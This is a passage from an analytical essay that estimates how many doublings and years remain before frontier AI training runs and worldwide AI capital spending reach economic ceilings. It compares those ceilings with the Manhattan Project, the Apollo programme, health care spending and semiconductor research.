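A narrow definition of AI investment could account for the rest of the gap. National accounts don't list AI separately, so Epoch AI's estimate for the United States adds up data-centre construction, networking equipment and some of the country's spending on computers. It estimates the AI part of computer spending by extending the 2015–2022 trend in computers' share of GDP to the present and counting only the spending above that trend. The result is too low if companies have put off buying ordinary office computers to pay for AI, and too high if they have bought more of them for unrelated reasons. Soto and colleagues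 also include software and power facilities in their own calculation.

Buying imported equipment also doesn't directly raise GDP. GDP counts what a country produces, so statisticians add up its spending and exports and subtract its imports. When an American company buys a $1 million server made in Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, imports rise by $1 million, and GDP doesn't change. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reports Federal Reserve economists' estimates that in the last quarter of 2025, AI-related investment added 0.75 percentage points to US growth and imports of AI equipment subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, the net contribution was 0.73 points, after imports had subtracted 0.45.

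Those figures are contributions to growth, not shares of output. An industry that makes up 3% of the economy adds nothing to growth in a year when its spending stays flat.

Subtracting imports makes sense when measuring how much AI investment has raised American production. It would be a mistake when setting a spending ceiling, because the company still had to find the $1 million. The world as a whole has no imports, which is one reason to prefer the ratio of worldwide spending to world output. The 3% figure still roughly indicates the burden if American companies and investors paid for everything. They do pay for most of it, since the four companies' plans for 2026 alone come to about 2.2% of US GDP.

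### From 100% down to total investment

If the world spent all its output on compute, nothing would be left for food, housing or the power stations that data centres need. A ceiling of 100% of output is useful only because nobody can dispute it, so it gives an upper bound on the time left even to someone who expects AI to be worth almost any price.

Total investment gives a tighter limit. Investment of every kind, including houses, roads, factories and machinery, is roughly a quarter of world output in national accounts, so AI capital spending of 0.8% of output is about 3% of all investment. To take all investment, AI companies would have to outbid everyone who wants to build anything else, and they need some of those other things built too. Spending would presumably stop rising well before then. The investment share can be higher, though. China has invested around two-fifths of its output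 for many years, and its households consume a correspondingly smaller share. A society could therefore build more data centres without giving up houses and roads by consuming less.

This limit applies to yearly capital spending. It has little bearing on electricity, which is a running cost and small by comparison. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* puts energy at 2–6% of the cost of developing a model.

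### The 1% figure

The most common ceiling is 1% of US GDP, which comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. Carey used it to suppose that the US government might spend up to $200 billion on one AI experiment. His source, the 2017 report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, puts the Manhattan Project's cost at $2 billion over three years, or nearly 1% of US GDP in 1945.

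That compares three years of spending with one year of output. Spread evenly, the project's spending would have been about 0.3% of output a year. Spending was uneven, but even if half of it fell in a single year, that year's share would have been under 0.5%. Carey's footnote nevertheless gives the project's peak spending as about 1%. The Apollo programme is a cleaner precedent, because Carey compares NASA's budget in its peak year, 1966, with that year's GDP and gets roughly 0.5%.

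The same footnote says that American spending on nuclear weapons in general ran at 4.5% of GDP for several years afterwards. That figure would support a much higher ceiling, but it too mixes periods. Allen and Chan's report puts nuclear weapons at an average of 30% of defence spending from 1947 to 1952 and defence spending at 15% of GDP in 1952, and multiplying the two gives 4.5%. But the Korean War was under way in 1952, and defence was a much smaller share of GDP in the late 1940s, so 4.5% applies at best to the end of the period.

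The 1% figure is defensible for Carey's question, which was about a single experiment. A single AI project with a total cost of 1% of one year's output would resemble the Manhattan Project in total cost. But it is a mistake to turn this into a limit of 1% of output every year, which is about three times what the precedent supports and adds 1.6 doublings in the formula for years left.

I think the bigger problem with the precedent, whichever way one does the division, is that we know what the Manhattan Project cost but not how much more the government would have paid. In 1944 the United States was spending about two-fifths of its output on the war, and its car factories had almost stopped making cars for civilians. A government prepared to do that would surely have found another 1% of output for a weapon it thought might decide the war. Its limit for the bomb was therefore higher than what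 it paid, and possibly much higher.

The ceiling on spending depends on what people think is at stake. The United States spent two-fifths of its output on fighting in 1944, 15% on defence in 1952 and about 0.5% on the Apollo programme, though its capacity to produce hadn't shrunk. A ceiling of 10% or more of output would have precedents if a government came to see AI as a matter of national survival, but the Apollo figure would be a better guide if it saw AI as a matter of prestige.

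One percent of US GDP, about $330 billion, is too low to be the limit on the whole industry's yearly spending. Four companies plan to spend more than twice that in 2026, in peacetime and mostly without government money. It could still be a limit for a single training run, but it is over a hundred times the likely cost of the largest run today.

### When more spending stops paying

Private companies spend on compute because they expect to earn the money back, so they reach their ceiling when they no longer expect to earn back another dollar of spending. If hardware loses about 30% of its value in a year and investors want a 10% return, each extra dollar of hardware has to bring in about 40 cents in its first year, after electricity and other running costs. Buildings last longer, so a dollar spent on them can bring in less that year. The ceiling depends on the return on the last dollar spent,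 which can fall too low while the investment as a whole is still profitable.

This ceiling depends on expectations about future customers, so nobody can look it up in national accounts. It can rise or fall within weeks, and companies can spend past it if they expect too much.

Companies may reach the limit of what their own earnings can pay for before they reach the ceiling set by economic output. That seems to have happened in 2026. Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, against plus $24.5 billion a year earlier. According to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), Amazon and Meta also spent more cash than they took in, while Microsoft did not. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle issued $218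 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year.

Investors have started to object. The four largest spenders lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after reporting their third-quarter results. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* quotes a portfolio manager who described the market as "scratching its head" over how the spending would pay off. Yet the companies kept their plans almost unchanged, and Google says it has more demand for its data centres than it can meet. A fall in share prices lowers the ceiling somewhat, because it makes raising money by selling shares more expensive, but it isn't good evidence that spending has reached the ceiling.

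### Which costs go with which ceilings

Worldwide AI capital spending is a yearly flow, so it can be compared with other yearly flows, such as total investment, wartime military budgets or NASA's budget in 1966. A cluster's price is a one-time cost, which can be compared with the total cost of another large project. To express it as a share of a year's output, one first spreads it over the cluster's life. A $20 billion cluster that lasts four years costs $5 billion a year.

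The amortised cost of a run is the hardest cost to compare with a ceiling, because nobody can train a frontier model at that price without access to a far more expensive cluster. It is useful for judging whether a model will earn back what it cost to train. If the $200 billion in Carey's experiment were the amortised cost, and the hardware cost 20 times as much as the run, as it did for GPT-4, someone would first have to buy a $4 trillion cluster, about a fifth of US GDP at the time. Longer runs would lower that ratio, and the owner could use the cluster for other work afterwards, but at a ratio of 20 the cluster's price would reach a given limit about four doublings before the run's amortised cost did.

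A company's yearly compute bill is better compared with its revenue and the money it can raise than with national output, since one company can run out of money while the world's spending on compute continues to rise. Anthropic expects $84.6 billion after fees from its share sale and a private placement, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That would pay for about two years of compute at the third quarter's rate, or much less if the bill keeps quadrupling every year.

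Dividing a multi-year contract by one year's GDP overstates annual spending, as it does with the Manhattan Project's three-year total. Anthropic has disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Only $70.7 billion of that, or about 0.2% of US GDP, is due in the year to September 2027, and many of the payments extend as far as 2045. Dividing the full amount by one year of GDP gives 2.7%, which would make a single company look almost as large as the world's entire AI investment.

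## The doublings and years left on current figures

A single training run would have to cost about a thousand times as much as it does now to reach 1% of world output. At the recent rate of growth, that would take a little over seven years. Worldwide capital spending on AI has much less room to grow, and at its own recent rate it would reach 10% of world output in about five years. The two estimates constrain each other because the cost of a run is part of what the world spends on AI compute and can't grow faster than that total forever.

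### One training run

Extrapolating from Grok 4 gave a cost of roughly $2 billion for the most expensive run of late 2026. The size of the data centre gives a second estimate, which is lower. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcast host Dwarkesh, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, that Anthropic pre-trained its Mythos model on less than 200 megawatts of capacity for about two months. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) He put the cost of compute at $10–15 million a year per megawatt, so that stage cost at most

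200 × $10–15 million × 2/12 ≈ $330–500 million

Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for completing tasks, came afterwards and used less power at any one time, though it may have lasted longer. The whole run could therefore have cost between $500 million and $1 billion. These figures are an outsider's estimates. Mythos also dates from early 2026, so a run that starts now probably costs more. A starting cost of $1 billion seems a reasonable compromise. Starting from $2 billion instead would take one doubling, or nearly nine months, off the results.

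The ceiling in this count is 1% of world output, or $1.2 trillion. No precedent supports that exact sum. It takes the percentage that Carey drew from the Manhattan Project and applies it to the world instead of the United States, which makes the limit about 3.6 times as high in dollars. From $1 billion, the number of doublings left is

log₂($1.2 trillion ÷ $1 billion) = log₂(1,200) ≈ 10.2

Spending on a run grows about 2.7-fold a year after inflation. World output grows about 3%, a round figure close to its recent average. The share therefore grows 2.7 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 2.62-fold, or 1.39 doublings, a year, and

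years left = 10.2 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 7.4

Counting from November 2026, the run would reach the ceiling in early 2034. The economy would be about a quarter larger by then, so the run would cost about $1.5 trillion in today's dollars. It would use about 27,000 times as much compute as a run does now, because spending would be 1,500 times higher and cheaper chips would provide 18 times as much compute per dollar.

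### How much each input moves the date

The table gives the years left for a run that costs $1 billion today, with output growing 3% a year.

| Ceiling for one run | Doublings left | Spending grows 1.7× a year | 2.4× | 2.7× | 3.5× | 4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of US GDP ($330 billion) | 8.4 | 11.6 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 1% of world output ($1.2 trillion) | 10.2 | 14.1 | 8.4 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
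| 10% of world output | 13.6 | 18.7 | 11.1 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| All world output | 16.9 | 23.3 | 13.8 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 8.6 |

The 2.4× and 3.5× columns are the ends of the range that direct estimates of training costs support. The 1.7× column is the growth rate of the industry's total spending. A training run's cost could grow no faster than this if its share of the total could no longer rise. In the 4× column, chips no longer get cheaper, so developers have to spend more for any growth in compute, and spending would reach the ceiling 2.1 years sooner.

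At 2.7-fold growth, a ceiling ten times as high adds 2.4 years and a starting cost ten times as high subtracts 2.4 years, because only the ratio of ceiling to cost enters the formula. A tenfold error matters more if spending grows more slowly, because each doubling takes longer. At 1.7-fold growth, it changes the estimate by 4.6 years.

Small errors in the growth rate change the date spending reaches the ceiling much more than small errors in the starting cost. If the run actually costs $1.1 billion, it has 0.14 fewer doublings to go and reaches the ceiling about five weeks sooner. If the starting cost is right but spending grows 2.43-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold, which is also an error of a tenth, the date moves back by almost eleven months. An error in the growth factor compounds every year, whereas the percentage error from a wrong starting cost stays constant. After 7.4 years of growing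 a tenth more slowly, spending would be less than half of what the original trend implied. As a rule of thumb, with n years left, a small percentage error in the growth factor moves the date n times as far as the same percentage error in the starting cost.

These numbers are uncertain by more than a tenth. Changing the growth rate from 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold moves the date by 2.6 years, and the starting cost would have to be wrong by a factor of 12 to move it as much. Output growth has little effect at ordinary rates, since 6% a year instead of 3% would add less than three months. The ceiling is the biggest unknown, with different rows of the table giving anything from 6 to 12 years when all else is equal.

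### Worldwide capital spending

Worldwide capital spending on AI is about a thousand times the cost of one run, so it starts ten doublings nearer to any given ceiling. A higher ceiling is appropriate, because this spending covers the whole industry. Ten percent of world output is $12 trillion a year, or about two-fifths of everything the world invests. The United States devoted a larger share than that to defence in 1952, so a country has managed something similar, though under threat of war. From $1 trillion, there are

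log₂($12 trillion ÷ $1 trillion) = log₂(12) ≈ 3.6

doublings left. At the large cloud companies' recent growth of 70% a year, they would take 5.0 years. At the 2.7-fold growth of frontier training costs, they would take 2.6.

| Ceiling for worldwide AI capital spending | Doublings left | Spending grows 1.4× a year | 1.7× | 2× | 2.7× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of world output | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
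| 10% | 3.6 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 25% (all investment) | 4.9 | 11.1 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 15.6 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 5.0 |

The 2% row roughly matches the spending already planned by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as a share of US GDP. If the ceiling for worldwide spending were the same share of world GDP, the industry would reach it in less than two years at its present growth rate.

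Recent accounts support a growth rate of 70% or slightly more. The four companies' spending rose by over 80% in the year to the third quarter, and they plan to spend another $232 billion in the fourth, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. That would be a yearly rate of about $930 billion.

Forecasts for 2027 range more widely. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reported in July that Wall Street expected the four companies' spending could pass $1 trillion in 2027, up at least 43% from about $700 billion. The Bank of America estimate reported by LaC News24 implies growth of at most about 60%. Neither figure necessarily covers newcomers such as SpaceX, which Finance.ua reports plans to raise its capital spending from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in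 2027. That increase equals about a quarter of what the four companies will spend this year. Patel expects the worldwide total to rise from slightly over $1 trillion to about $2 trillion. Growth of 70% lies between these forecasts, but one year of rapid growth is weak evidence about the four years after it.

The starting figure matters more here than it did for a single run, because so few doublings are left. If only half of the $1 trillion is spending on AI, the industry gains one doubling, which at 70% growth adds 1.4 years to a total of five. A fast-growing industry also spends more in a year than the cost of the capacity it switches on that year, because it has to pay for later capacity in advance. Patel points out that servers and networking for 100 gigawatts of new capacity would cost about $5 trillion at current prices, but that builders would also have to pay that year for the next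 year's buildings and for turbines needed later still, bringing the bill to $7–10 trillion.

From this, Dwarkesh concluded that capital spending could plausibly be close to $10 trillion a year by the end of 2030, or nearly a tenth of the world economy. Reaching that level from $1 trillion would take growth of about 1.8-fold a year, so his timeline is close to the five years in the table. However, he was working out what continued growth would require, and he wondered whether people would allow it.

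### Why a run can outgrow total spending

The cost of a run has been growing 2.7-fold a year while the industry's capital spending has grown 1.7-fold. To see how long that can last, one can write the run's share of output as a product:

run ÷ output = (run ÷ company's compute) × (company's compute ÷ all AI compute) × (all AI compute ÷ output)

The company's compute and all AI compute cancel out, so the equation is true whatever their values are. It is useful because a run can use a larger share of its company's compute, and a company can have a larger share of all AI compute, without the world spending more. Neither share can exceed 100%.

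A $1 billion run is 2% of the $50 billion OpenAI expects to spend on compute in 2026. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated in May 2026 that the company used 10–15%, or about an eighth, of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If $50 billion pays for an eighth of the compute, using all of it for a year would cost about $400 billion at the same prices. That is well under the $1 trillion of capital spending, because much of this year's spending is on chips that will mostly be used in later years. OpenAI's share has probably risen since then, in which case $400 billion is slightly too high.

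| Ratio | Value now | Doublings before it reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|
| One run ÷ OpenAI's compute | 2% | 5.6 |
| OpenAI's compute ÷ all AI compute | 12.5% | 3.0 |
| Yearly cost of all AI compute ÷ world output | 0.33% | 8.2 |

The doublings add up to 16.9, the same total as for a run that takes all of world output. More than half come from shifting compute between uses and companies. But even a run that used every AI chip in the world for a year would cost only $400 billion, a third of the 1% ceiling. Reaching the ceiling would take another 1.6 doublings, which could come only from higher total spending.

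According to You, the computing power of the world's AI chips tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's roughly quadrupled. Dividing by Epoch AI's hardware gain of 1.49 gives spending growth of 2.0-fold for the world and 2.7-fold for OpenAI. OpenAI's growth is thus the product of 2.0-fold growth in the whole market and 1.33-fold growth in its share of that market. The compute used for a frontier run has also grown about fourfold a year, so its share of OpenAI's compute has stayed roughly constant.

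The market is growing faster (2.0-fold a year) than capital spending (1.7-fold) because the stock of chips is still young, and each year's purchases add far more chips than companies retire. If capital spending keeps growing 1.7-fold a year, growth in the cost of using the whole stock will slow towards that rate. Frontier companies would then have to increase their market share more than 1.33-fold a year to maintain their own growth rate.

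### How much of the world's AI compute frontier companies use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity each of five leading developers used at the end of 2025, in the equivalent of Nvidia H100 chips. Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but they hadn't switched all of them on. If chips take about three months to go into service, 16 million were in operation, compared with only 12 million if they take six months. The last column below uses the 16 million figure.

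| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the world's operational compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

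OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18% of the compute, in line with You's earlier estimate of 15–20%. All five had 38%. If only 12 million H100 equivalents were running, the two companies had 24% and the five had about half. The remaining compute ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, smaller developers' language models, and image, robotics and biology models, among other things.

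The OpenAI estimate is the most solid. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed into chips, using the mix that Nvidia was selling. As a check, it also estimates the number from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and gets 1.64 million chips. The Anthropic figure rests largely on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, and a competitor's claim may not be reliable. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, only 42% of OpenAI's, although according to the memo it had about three-quarters as much power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips.

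The two methods agree much less well about the end of 2024. Power capacity implies that OpenAI had 384,000 H100 equivalents, while the cloud bill implies 506,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the cloud method. Since the world's compute tripled, OpenAI's share rose by half on the first estimate and hardly at all on the second. Epoch AI has good reasons to prefer the power figures, which need fewer assumptions, but the growth rate is much less certain than the near-perfect agreement for 2025 suggests.

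### When their share could run out

In You's example, two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share rises by a third a year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

| Yearly growth of the two companies' compute and the world's | Growth in their share | Years from 20% to 50% | Years from 20% to 80% |
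|---|---|---|---|
| 3.24× and 3× | 1.08× | 11.9 | 18.0 |
| 4× and 3× | 1.33× | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 4× and 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The top row uses OpenAI's growth as measured by its cloud bill. In the bottom row, the world's total has slowed to the 2.5-fold growth of new chip sales. The years in the table depend on the gap between two large growth rates, so fairly small errors in either rate change them a lot. The middle row is a sensible guess for the next few years, but nobody has measured that gap well enough to rule out the other two.

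Evidence from 2026 suggests that the share is still rising. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. The company spent 3.8 times as much on them in the first half of 2026. This spending grew far faster than total spending, though higher rental prices account for some of the increase. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. This would be more than three times its likely bill for 2026.

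Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will take about 30% of the 2026 additions and 40–50% of the 2027 additions. If the world starts with roughly 17 gigawatts, the power that 16 million H100 equivalents would need, the two companies' share of total capacity would rise from about a fifth to 26% at the end of 2026 and 36% a year later. Taking half of the 2028 additions would bring them to 42%, about the same as in You's example. They would need about 70% of those additions to pass 50%. Patel's claim that they will control most of the world's usable compute by then relies partly on their having a disproportionate share of newer chips, which do more work per watt.

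A company can gain share by renting a competitor's data center. You describes how Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which accounts for nearly 2% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. The deal shifted share from xAI to Anthropic without requiring any new chips. But Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for that site and part of a second one, possibly well above the usual price. Patel thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25–50 million a year per megawatt to get 70% of the world's compute, two to four times the ordinary rate. A company bidding for a larger share therefore gets less compute per dollar, and its costs rise faster than the 2.7-fold trend even though total compute stays the same.

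The two companies are also unlikely to get close to 100%. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI chips and make a lot of money from advertising systems that run on them. Other buyers have reserved capacity under long contracts. In You's example, a limit of 50% would stop the two companies' gains after about three years instead of five and a half.

Once frontier companies can't increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips, according to You's calculation. The 2.7× column in the table of capital spending would apply to the whole industry. Starting from $1 trillion, spending would reach 10% of world output in 2.6 years. If the industry's spending had already grown 70% a year for three years before the two companies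 ran out of share to gain, only 1.4 doublings would be left, and they would take one more year.

The world's compute growth also depends partly on AI taking a larger share of chip-factory capacity, which can't exceed 100%. Dwarkesh, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, splits threefold yearly growth into three factors: 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from AI taking factory capacity away from phones and other devices. He expects AI's share of N3, an advanced chip-making process, to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. Going from 60% to 100% would be a 1.7-fold increase, which is less than one year's growth at 1.8. After that, better chips and new factories alone would give growth of about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, two companies that had 20% of the world's compute and kept quadrupling theirs each year would have all of it in under two years. Dwarkesh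 gave himself two hours to write the post, so his factors are rough, but these results don't depend much on their exact values.

### How much of a company's compute one run can take

A frontier training run uses a small share of its company's compute. A two-month run on 200 megawatts uses about 1.7% of the annual compute of a company with 2 gigawatts, and Patel says that Anthropic had multiple gigawatts when it trained Mythos. By Denain and Wu's estimates, all of OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about 7% of its $6.8 billion cloud bill. OpenAI's bill has since grown about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold, so a run whose cost grows 2.7-fold a year takes up a slightly smaller share of the bill each year.

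The largest training run's share of compute has room to grow. Patel divides a typical frontier developer's compute into about 50% for research, 10% for developing the models it will release and 40% for serving customers. At Anthropic, training, research and internal use make up at least 66% of compute spending. If a company raised the largest run from 2% of its compute to 10%, it would gain 2.3 doublings, enough for 1.7 years of growth at the recent rate. If it could use all of the 66% for that run, it would gain five doublings.

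A company that used all its compute for one training run would have none left for the experiments it needs to decide what to train. Patel also gives practical reasons why Anthropic couldn't simply have trained Mythos on everything it had. Its chips are at many sites, a run is hard to coordinate across them, and generating more attempts during reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily improve the model. He still expects training to take up a larger share of compute as AI systems automate research, because doing research and training the next model would become harder to separate. That would be a change from recent years, when the cost of training runs kept growing without a rise in this share.

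### Combining the limits

The limits on a run's part of its company's compute, on the company's part of the world's and on the world's spending multiply to give a limit on the run. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic end up with 80% of the world's AI compute, as in You's example, and that each has half of it. If one of them uses 10% of its compute for a single run while the world spends 10% of output on AI compute, the run costs

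10% × 40% × 10% = 0.4% of world output

That is about $480 billion at today's output, or 8.9 doublings above $1 billion, and would take 6.4 years. (Here the yearly cost of using AI chips stands in for capital spending. The two are far apart now, but they should come closer together at the ceiling, when companies mostly buy chips to replace old ones.)

| Ceiling for all AI compute | Years left if a run stays at 2% of company compute | Years left if it rises to 10% |
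|---|---|---|
| 2% of world output | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| 25% (as much as all investment today) | 5.7 | 7.4 |

The 7.4 years in the bottom right corner match the original count for one run, because 10% × 40% × 25% is exactly 1%. A run that costs 1% of world output is therefore far less modest than it sounds. Even if one company had 40% of the world's AI compute and used a tenth of it for a single run, total AI spending would have to reach 25% of world output, as much as the world now invests in everything.

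The ratios also have to rise fast enough for the cost of a frontier run to keep growing 2.7-fold a year until total spending reaches its ceiling. With a 10% ceiling for all AI compute and runs that rise to 10% of company compute, worldwide spending needs to grow about 1.75-fold a year, close to its recent pace. If runs stay at 2% of company compute, worldwide spending needs to grow 2.1-fold a year. If it grew only 1.7-fold, growth in the cost of frontier runs would slow before total spending reached its ceiling.

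## Why a slow rise in share can last for decades and a fast one cannot

At its recent pace, AI capital spending would reach 10% of world output in about five years. Other kinds of spending have grown faster than the economy for much longer. US health care spending has been a rising share of output since at least 1960 and is still far from all of it. But that share takes about 35 years to double, while AI capital spending's share doubles in less than a year and a half.

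### How long a tenfold rise takes

A tenfold rise in share is 3.3 doublings, whatever the starting share. Under the formula for years left, the time this takes varies widely with how fast the share grows.

| Yearly growth of the share | Years to double | Years to rise tenfold | Years to rise a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 231 | 463 |
| 2% | 35 | 116 | 233 |
| 7% | 10 | 34 | 68 |
| 62% | 1.4 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
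| 160% | 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

The bottom two rows roughly match AI's rates. The large cloud companies' capital spending has been growing about 70% a year in current dollars. If output in current dollars grows about 5% a year, that spending's share of output rises 62% a year. With 3% output growth, as in the earlier count, the share rises 65% a year, which shortens the tenfold rise by two months. The cost of a frontier training run grows 2.7-fold a year after inflation, which raises its share of output by about 160% a year.

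Going from 1% to 2% annual growth almost exactly halves the time a share takes to rise tenfold. At high rates, the time falls somewhat less than in proportion. Growth of 160% is 2.6 times as fast as growth of 62%, but it only halves the time. The starting share matters much less, because the time depends on it only through its logarithm. Starting from a share ten times smaller adds the time for one more tenfold rise, which is over a century at 2% growth and under five years at 62%.

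A slow rise is also easier to live with, because everything else can keep growing. Each year's increase in spending, as a fraction of output, is the share times the growth rate of spending. It uses up all of the year's economic growth when

share = output growth ÷ spending growth

Suppose the economy grows 3% a year. If the share of output spent on something rises 2% a year, that spending grows about 5% a year and takes all of the economy's growth once it reaches 59% of output. If the share rises 62% a year, this happens at only 4.5% of output, and at 160% a year it happens at 1.8%. Beyond that point, spending on everything else has to fall each year.

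Worldwide AI capital spending, now about 0.8% of output, would reach 4.5% in about three and a half years. Reaching 10% would take more than another year and a half, during which the rest of the world economy would have to shrink unless economic growth sped up. I think this is a better reason to doubt that spending will reach 10% on schedule than how large a share 10% is.

### Health care

US health care spending rose from about 5% of GDP in 1960 to 18.0% in 2024. These figures come from the official accounts, which start in 1960 and are published in *Historical* by CMS, the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme. The share grew 3.6-fold in 64 years, which is 1.85 doublings, or 2.0% a year. At that rate, it would reach 100% in about another 86 years.

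Health spending grows only slightly faster than the economy each year. California Health Care Foundation (2026) reports that health spending grew 7.2% in 2024 while GDP grew 5.3%, so health care's share of GDP rose by 1.8% in relative terms. Health spending rose by about $360 billion and GDP by about $1.5 trillion, so health care accounted for roughly a quarter of that year's growth. If AI capital spending kept growing at its present pace, it would account for nearly a fifth of the world's economic growth next year, starting from a share of 0.8%, compared with 18% for health care.

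The growth of health spending's share of GDP has slowed, so even a rate of 2% a year makes the rise look more exponential than it was. The share was 6.9% in 1970, 12.1% in 1990 and 17.3% in 2010, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health spending as a percentage of GDP*. It rose almost linearly, gaining 5.2 percentage points in each twenty-year period, so its growth rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% a year. Between 2010 and 2024 it grew only about 0.3% a year.

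One might suspect that the long rise was simply waste, and that Americans would have stopped it if their insurance system had let them. The economists Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, published in 2007, argue that people may reasonably choose a rising share. In their model, people can spend income on consumption, which makes each year of life better, or on health, which adds years. The best split satisfies

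*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = health elasticity ÷ consumption elasticity

where *s* is health's share of spending. The health elasticity is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending goes up 1%. The consumption elasticity is the percentage by which the value of a year of life rises when consumption goes up 1%. As people get richer, the consumption elasticity falls, because a third car adds less to life than the first one did. An extra year of life doesn't lose its value in the same way, so the share going to health rises.

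Suppose the value of a year of life is 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption, and the health elasticity is fixed at 0.02. These numbers are only illustrative, but the model allows a function of this shape. When consumption is 5, the elasticity of the value of a year of life with respect to consumption is 0.25, and the best health share is 7%. When consumption is 10, that elasticity falls to 0.11 and the best share roughly doubles to 15%, even though what people want has not changed.

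Hall and Jones have a planner choose the best split and leave out insurance and government programmes, so their result doesn't show that actual US spending is well judged. They point out that health's share has risen in virtually every advanced country, under very different systems, which makes it hard to blame American insurance for all of the rise. They also say the share would stop growing if more health spending no longer extended life, for instance because nobody could live past 100.

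Their model projects an optimal share above 30% by the middle of the century. Getting from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2050 would take growth of about 2% a year, which is the average since 1960 but far above the pace since 2010. (Hall and Jones measure health against consumption plus government purchases rather than GDP, so their shares run a little higher.)

The health case shows that people can let one kind of spending outgrow the economy for two generations, and may be right to. But the share in that example doubled because income slightly more than doubled, which takes about 40 years at 2% income growth per person. A preference that changes with income can't explain or support an AI share that doubles every year or so, unless incomes start growing at a similar speed.

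### Chip research

Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, gave buyers exponentially more for their money, which looks like the opposite of health care. The gains apparently came from ingenuity, but sustaining them took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the research effort needed to keep up the doubling rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The final version, published in 2020, still puts the figure at "more than 18 times."

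"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides the research and development spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the average earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number has grown 18-fold since 1971, while transistor density has kept doubling at about the same pace, so each researcher now achieves one-eighteenth as much. At that productivity, a team the size of 1971's would need 36 years for one doubling, rather than two. This exaggerates a little, because a smaller team would have used up the easy ideas more slowly.

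The 18-fold figure depends on what counts as semiconductor R&D. The lowest estimate from Bloom and colleagues is an eightfold rise, or three doublings, which they get by weighting each firm's spending by the fraction of its patents that concern semiconductors. A broader measure, which counts all the R&D of specialist chip firms, gives a 26-fold rise.

Share rose less than the 18-fold rise in effort, because effort also grows with the number of workers. Wages roughly follow output per worker, so spending divided by wages is approximately spending's share of output multiplied by the number of workers. The US labour force nearly doubled over those years, from about 84 million to 156 million. Dividing by that growth leaves a rise in share of about tenfold, or 5.4% a year, with a range of roughly 3.5% to 6% for the narrower and broader measures. Some of the firms are foreign, so this share is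 a ratio to US output rather than a part of it.

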